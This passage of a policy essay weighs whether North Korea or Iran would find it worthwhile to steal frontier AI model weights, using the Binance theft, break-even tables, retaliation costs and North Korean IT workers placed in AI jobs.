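The methods used against Binance might also work against an AI developer, whose engineers likewise install coding tools, look for new jobs and hold credentials that let them run software on important servers. But copying a model could take longer than moving money. The hackers moved the Binance money in 20 minutes, according to Finance.ua, while the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take more than two hours to copy over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. Unlike stolen money, however, a copied file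 cannot be frozen.

### AI's part in the Binance theft

North Korea would have more reason to want a better model if AI had been crucial to the Binance theft, but reports conflict on whether it was. Binance says the hackers used one of its internal AI tools to reach the two engineers' computers, while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says they exploited a flaw in that tool.

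In HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the $9 billion appears to be in Australian dollars), Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, lists "AI techniques" among the hackers' methods. The article notes that Binance did not name the tool or explain how the hackers used it. Finance.ua says the hackers used AI to impersonate Binance's managers, but in Binance's account the supposed chief executive ran a fictitious company, not Binance.

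According to Binance, the AI tool was a weakness in the victim's defences rather than something the hackers brought with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns AI developers that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted information to unauthorised users. None of the reports says the hackers needed a frontier model of their own.

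### The income North Korea would give up

The cost of taking hackers off cryptocurrency theft depends on how much those hackers steal. South Korean officials estimated in 2024 that North Korea had about 8,400 hackers. If they all contributed equally to the $2 billion stolen in 2025, each brought in about $240,000, and reassigning 100 of them would forgo $24 million a year. Adding that to the $10 million budget raises the break-even prize from $200 million to $680 million ($34 million ÷ 0.05).

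The hackers surely don't all contribute equally, and a government would be foolish to move its best cryptocurrency thieves to stealing model weights. If 1,000 hackers were responsible for the whole $2 billion, then 100 of them would bring in $200 million a year on average, and the stolen model would have to be worth $4.2 billion to justify the investment.

But North Korea might not have to give up much cryptocurrency to steal model weights. Kimsuky mostly gathers intelligence, so giving its staff the job would mean fewer stolen documents but very little lost cryptocurrency. The number of exchanges worth robbing, or how fast middlemen can launder the proceeds, may also limit cryptocurrency thefts, in which case having 100 fewer hackers would hardly reduce the total.

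A record year also makes the model look more valuable. If the estimate used the 2026 total instead of $2 billion a year, the same 10% increase for six months would be worth $370 million instead of $100 million. But the hackers' time would also be worth more, about $88 million for 100 average hackers, and the break-even prize would rise to nearly $2 billion.

A better argument for theft is that the Binance money can buy North Korea fuel, food and smuggled chips, but not OpenAI's restricted hacking models, which the company won't sell it at any price. After a year like 2026, the leadership might care less about another $100 million than about something it can get only by stealing. This argument holds only if the leadership wants the model for more than money, since using it only to steal more cryptocurrency would be just another way to raise money.

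### The cost of retaliation

North Korea has faced few consequences for its past thefts. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within two days and asked companies to block the stolen money. Further sanctions would add little to those already in force.

Stealing a frontier model might bring a stronger response, because Washington could treat the model as a national security asset. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets ranked first in importance. This suggests that current policy is not clear enough and that a thief would have trouble predicting the response.

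Suppose North Korea thinks there is a 20% chance of being blamed and that retaliation would do $50 million of harm. The expected cost of retaliation is then $10 million. The next table shows how much the weights would have to be worth to justify the theft as each cost is added, using the lower figure of $24 million for lost income.

| Chance of success | Operation only ($10 million) | With lost income ($34 million) | With retaliation too ($44 million) |
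|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $680 million | $880 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $170 million | $220 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $68 million | $88 million |

With all three costs included, a $100 million model is worth stealing only if the chance of success is above 44%. If Kimsuky did the work and the leadership ignored retaliation, a 10% chance would be enough. So North Korea's decision probably depends more on who would do the work and how well developers guard their weights than on the $10 million.

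### Iran's trade-off

Iran has no hacking income comparable to the billions North Korea steals, so it lacks that reason to leave model weights alone. Before the 2026 war, Iran exported roughly 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, worth nearly $100 million at an assumed $65 a barrel. A model that brought in $100 million would have earned the state about as much as one day of oil exports.

If Iran assigned hackers to spend a year trying to break into an AI company in San Francisco, it would mainly give up the intelligence and defence work they could otherwise do. There is little public evidence of how Iran's leaders have set their hackers' priorities during the war, but they probably want warning of air strikes, information about Israeli and American forces, and people to protect Iranian banks and other networks from attack.

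The same rule works with break-ins instead of dollars. Suppose 100 Iranian hackers would get into four well-defended foreign networks in a year if they weren't trying to steal a model. If they have a 5% chance of stealing one, the model would have to give Iran at least 80 extra break-ins (4 ÷ 0.05) before free models caught up to justify the attempt. The single server in the earlier example could run about ten attacks a week, or 260 in six months, so in about three of every ten attacks, the stolen model would have to succeed where a free model would have failed.

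That isn't impossible, given how much better the best models did than Kimi K3 in the simulated attacks. But Iran would need 260 targets worth attacking and enough staff to prepare for them. If one of the networks it broke into belonged to the Israeli air force, though, Iran's leaders might value that network more than the other 79 together, and counting break-ins would understate the model's value.

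Timing is a bigger problem for Iran than for North Korea. A fourth-class operation takes about a year, while the war of June 2025 lasted twelve days. A country under attack has good reason to prefer drones and air defences it can use next month. Stealing a model would make more sense as preparation for a later war, if Iran's leaders expected a pause long enough to steal it and learn to use it.

Retaliation could also cost Iran far more. If the theft had a 20% chance of leading to air strikes that did $1 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $200 million. With a 5% chance of success, the model would have to be worth at least $4 billion to justify the theft. But if Iran's leaders believed the strikes were coming anyway, the theft would add almost nothing to that risk.

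An Iranian contractor would need a chance of success of just over 7% to break even, since a third-class operation costs up to $1 million and the average ransom estimated earlier, allowing for victims who refuse to pay, was about $14 million. Any retaliation would probably fall on the government. Even so, 7% is a high chance of success for ten people attacking a frontier developer, and most of them could make money more reliably by selling access to ransomware gangs.

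### When the hackers are already inside

The strongest objection to all these calculations is that they assume a government starts from nothing and sets out to steal a model. Its hackers might already be inside an AI developer for some other reason. They would then have already spent most of the money and effort a theft requires, and would only have to decide whether the weights are worth the extra effort.

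For example, suppose hackers are reading a developer's emails and come across a way to reach its weights. Copying them would take $200,000 of extra work and have a 30% chance of success. The attempt would also have a 50% chance of setting off an alarm and ending their access to the emails, which they value at $20 million. The expected cost is $10.2 million, so the weights would need to be worth only $34 million ($10.2 million ÷ 0.3) to justify the attempt.

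In this example, a $100 million model is well worth copying. Stealing a model might not be worthwhile if a free one will match it in a few weeks, because the attempt could end a valuable spying operation. The developer can also make the theft harder after a break-in. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. If the limit were 10 GB a day, copying the 1,000 GB model would take 100 days, giving the developer much more time to notice.

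North Korean hackers could get into an AI developer's systems almost by accident. The first engineer they reached at Binance was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, and employees of AI companies install such tools all the time. The experts RAND interviewed gave attackers in the fourth class more than an 80% chance of making progress through outside code that a company builds into its software. Malware meant for cryptocurrency holders might therefore land on the computer of someone who works on a frontier model. There are no public reports of this happening.

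A thief who comes across weights by chance has to take what is there, which could be an old model, a small one or a version made for a single customer. Planned theft costs more, but it lets the state choose the model and perhaps take it before release, when its lead over free models is longest.

### North Korean workers in AI jobs

North Korea's IT workers abroad are the best evidence that it could get inside AI companies cheaply. 38 North reported in February 2026 that some of them look for jobs at AI companies or in AI development, where they are paid, trained on the job and given access to the employer's technology. Most are there to earn money, but those with permission to steal intellectual property sometimes get assignments at short notice, as the government's priorities change.

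That arrangement would suit opportunistic theft. A worker who happened to get a job near valuable weights could tell a superior, who could assign someone to copy them. 38 North adds that technology these workers steal can help North Korea's AI projects. It mentions reports that the Reconnaissance General Bureau is setting up AI research units, including Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers and IT workers.

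Theft looks very cheap if North Korea already has a worker in place. If the worker earns North Korea $150,000 a year and would be fired after an attempt, trying to steal a $100 million model is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.15%. Retaliation would raise that threshold, but only to about 10% if it cost the $10 million used in the earlier example.

38 North's account does not mention model weights, though, and does not show that any North Korean has worked for a frontier developer. An "AI-focused" employer could be a small company that builds chatbots with someone else's model. The account's only detailed case, of the worker who used a language model in an interview, comes from an investigator's unpublished analysis. Other AI employers' interest in him may only show that they were hiring and paid well.

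Getting someone hired would also be only the first step. The experts consulted by RAND gave third-class attackers a chance of no more than 20% of placing a useful candidate at an average technology company. North Korea has since proved much better than that at getting ordinary remote jobs. Prosecutors in one American case alone described placements at more than 300 companies. But a new remote programmer would be unlikely to get access to frontier weights, which a developer can keep on a few closely watched servers.

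A North Korean IT worker at an AI developer would find it easier to steal source code or research methods than weights, because the developer can't lock up code and methods on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods are short enough to pass on in a conversation. They add that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. North Korea's IT workers are therefore best placed to steal what their country is least able to use, although North Korea could pass it to a country with more chips.
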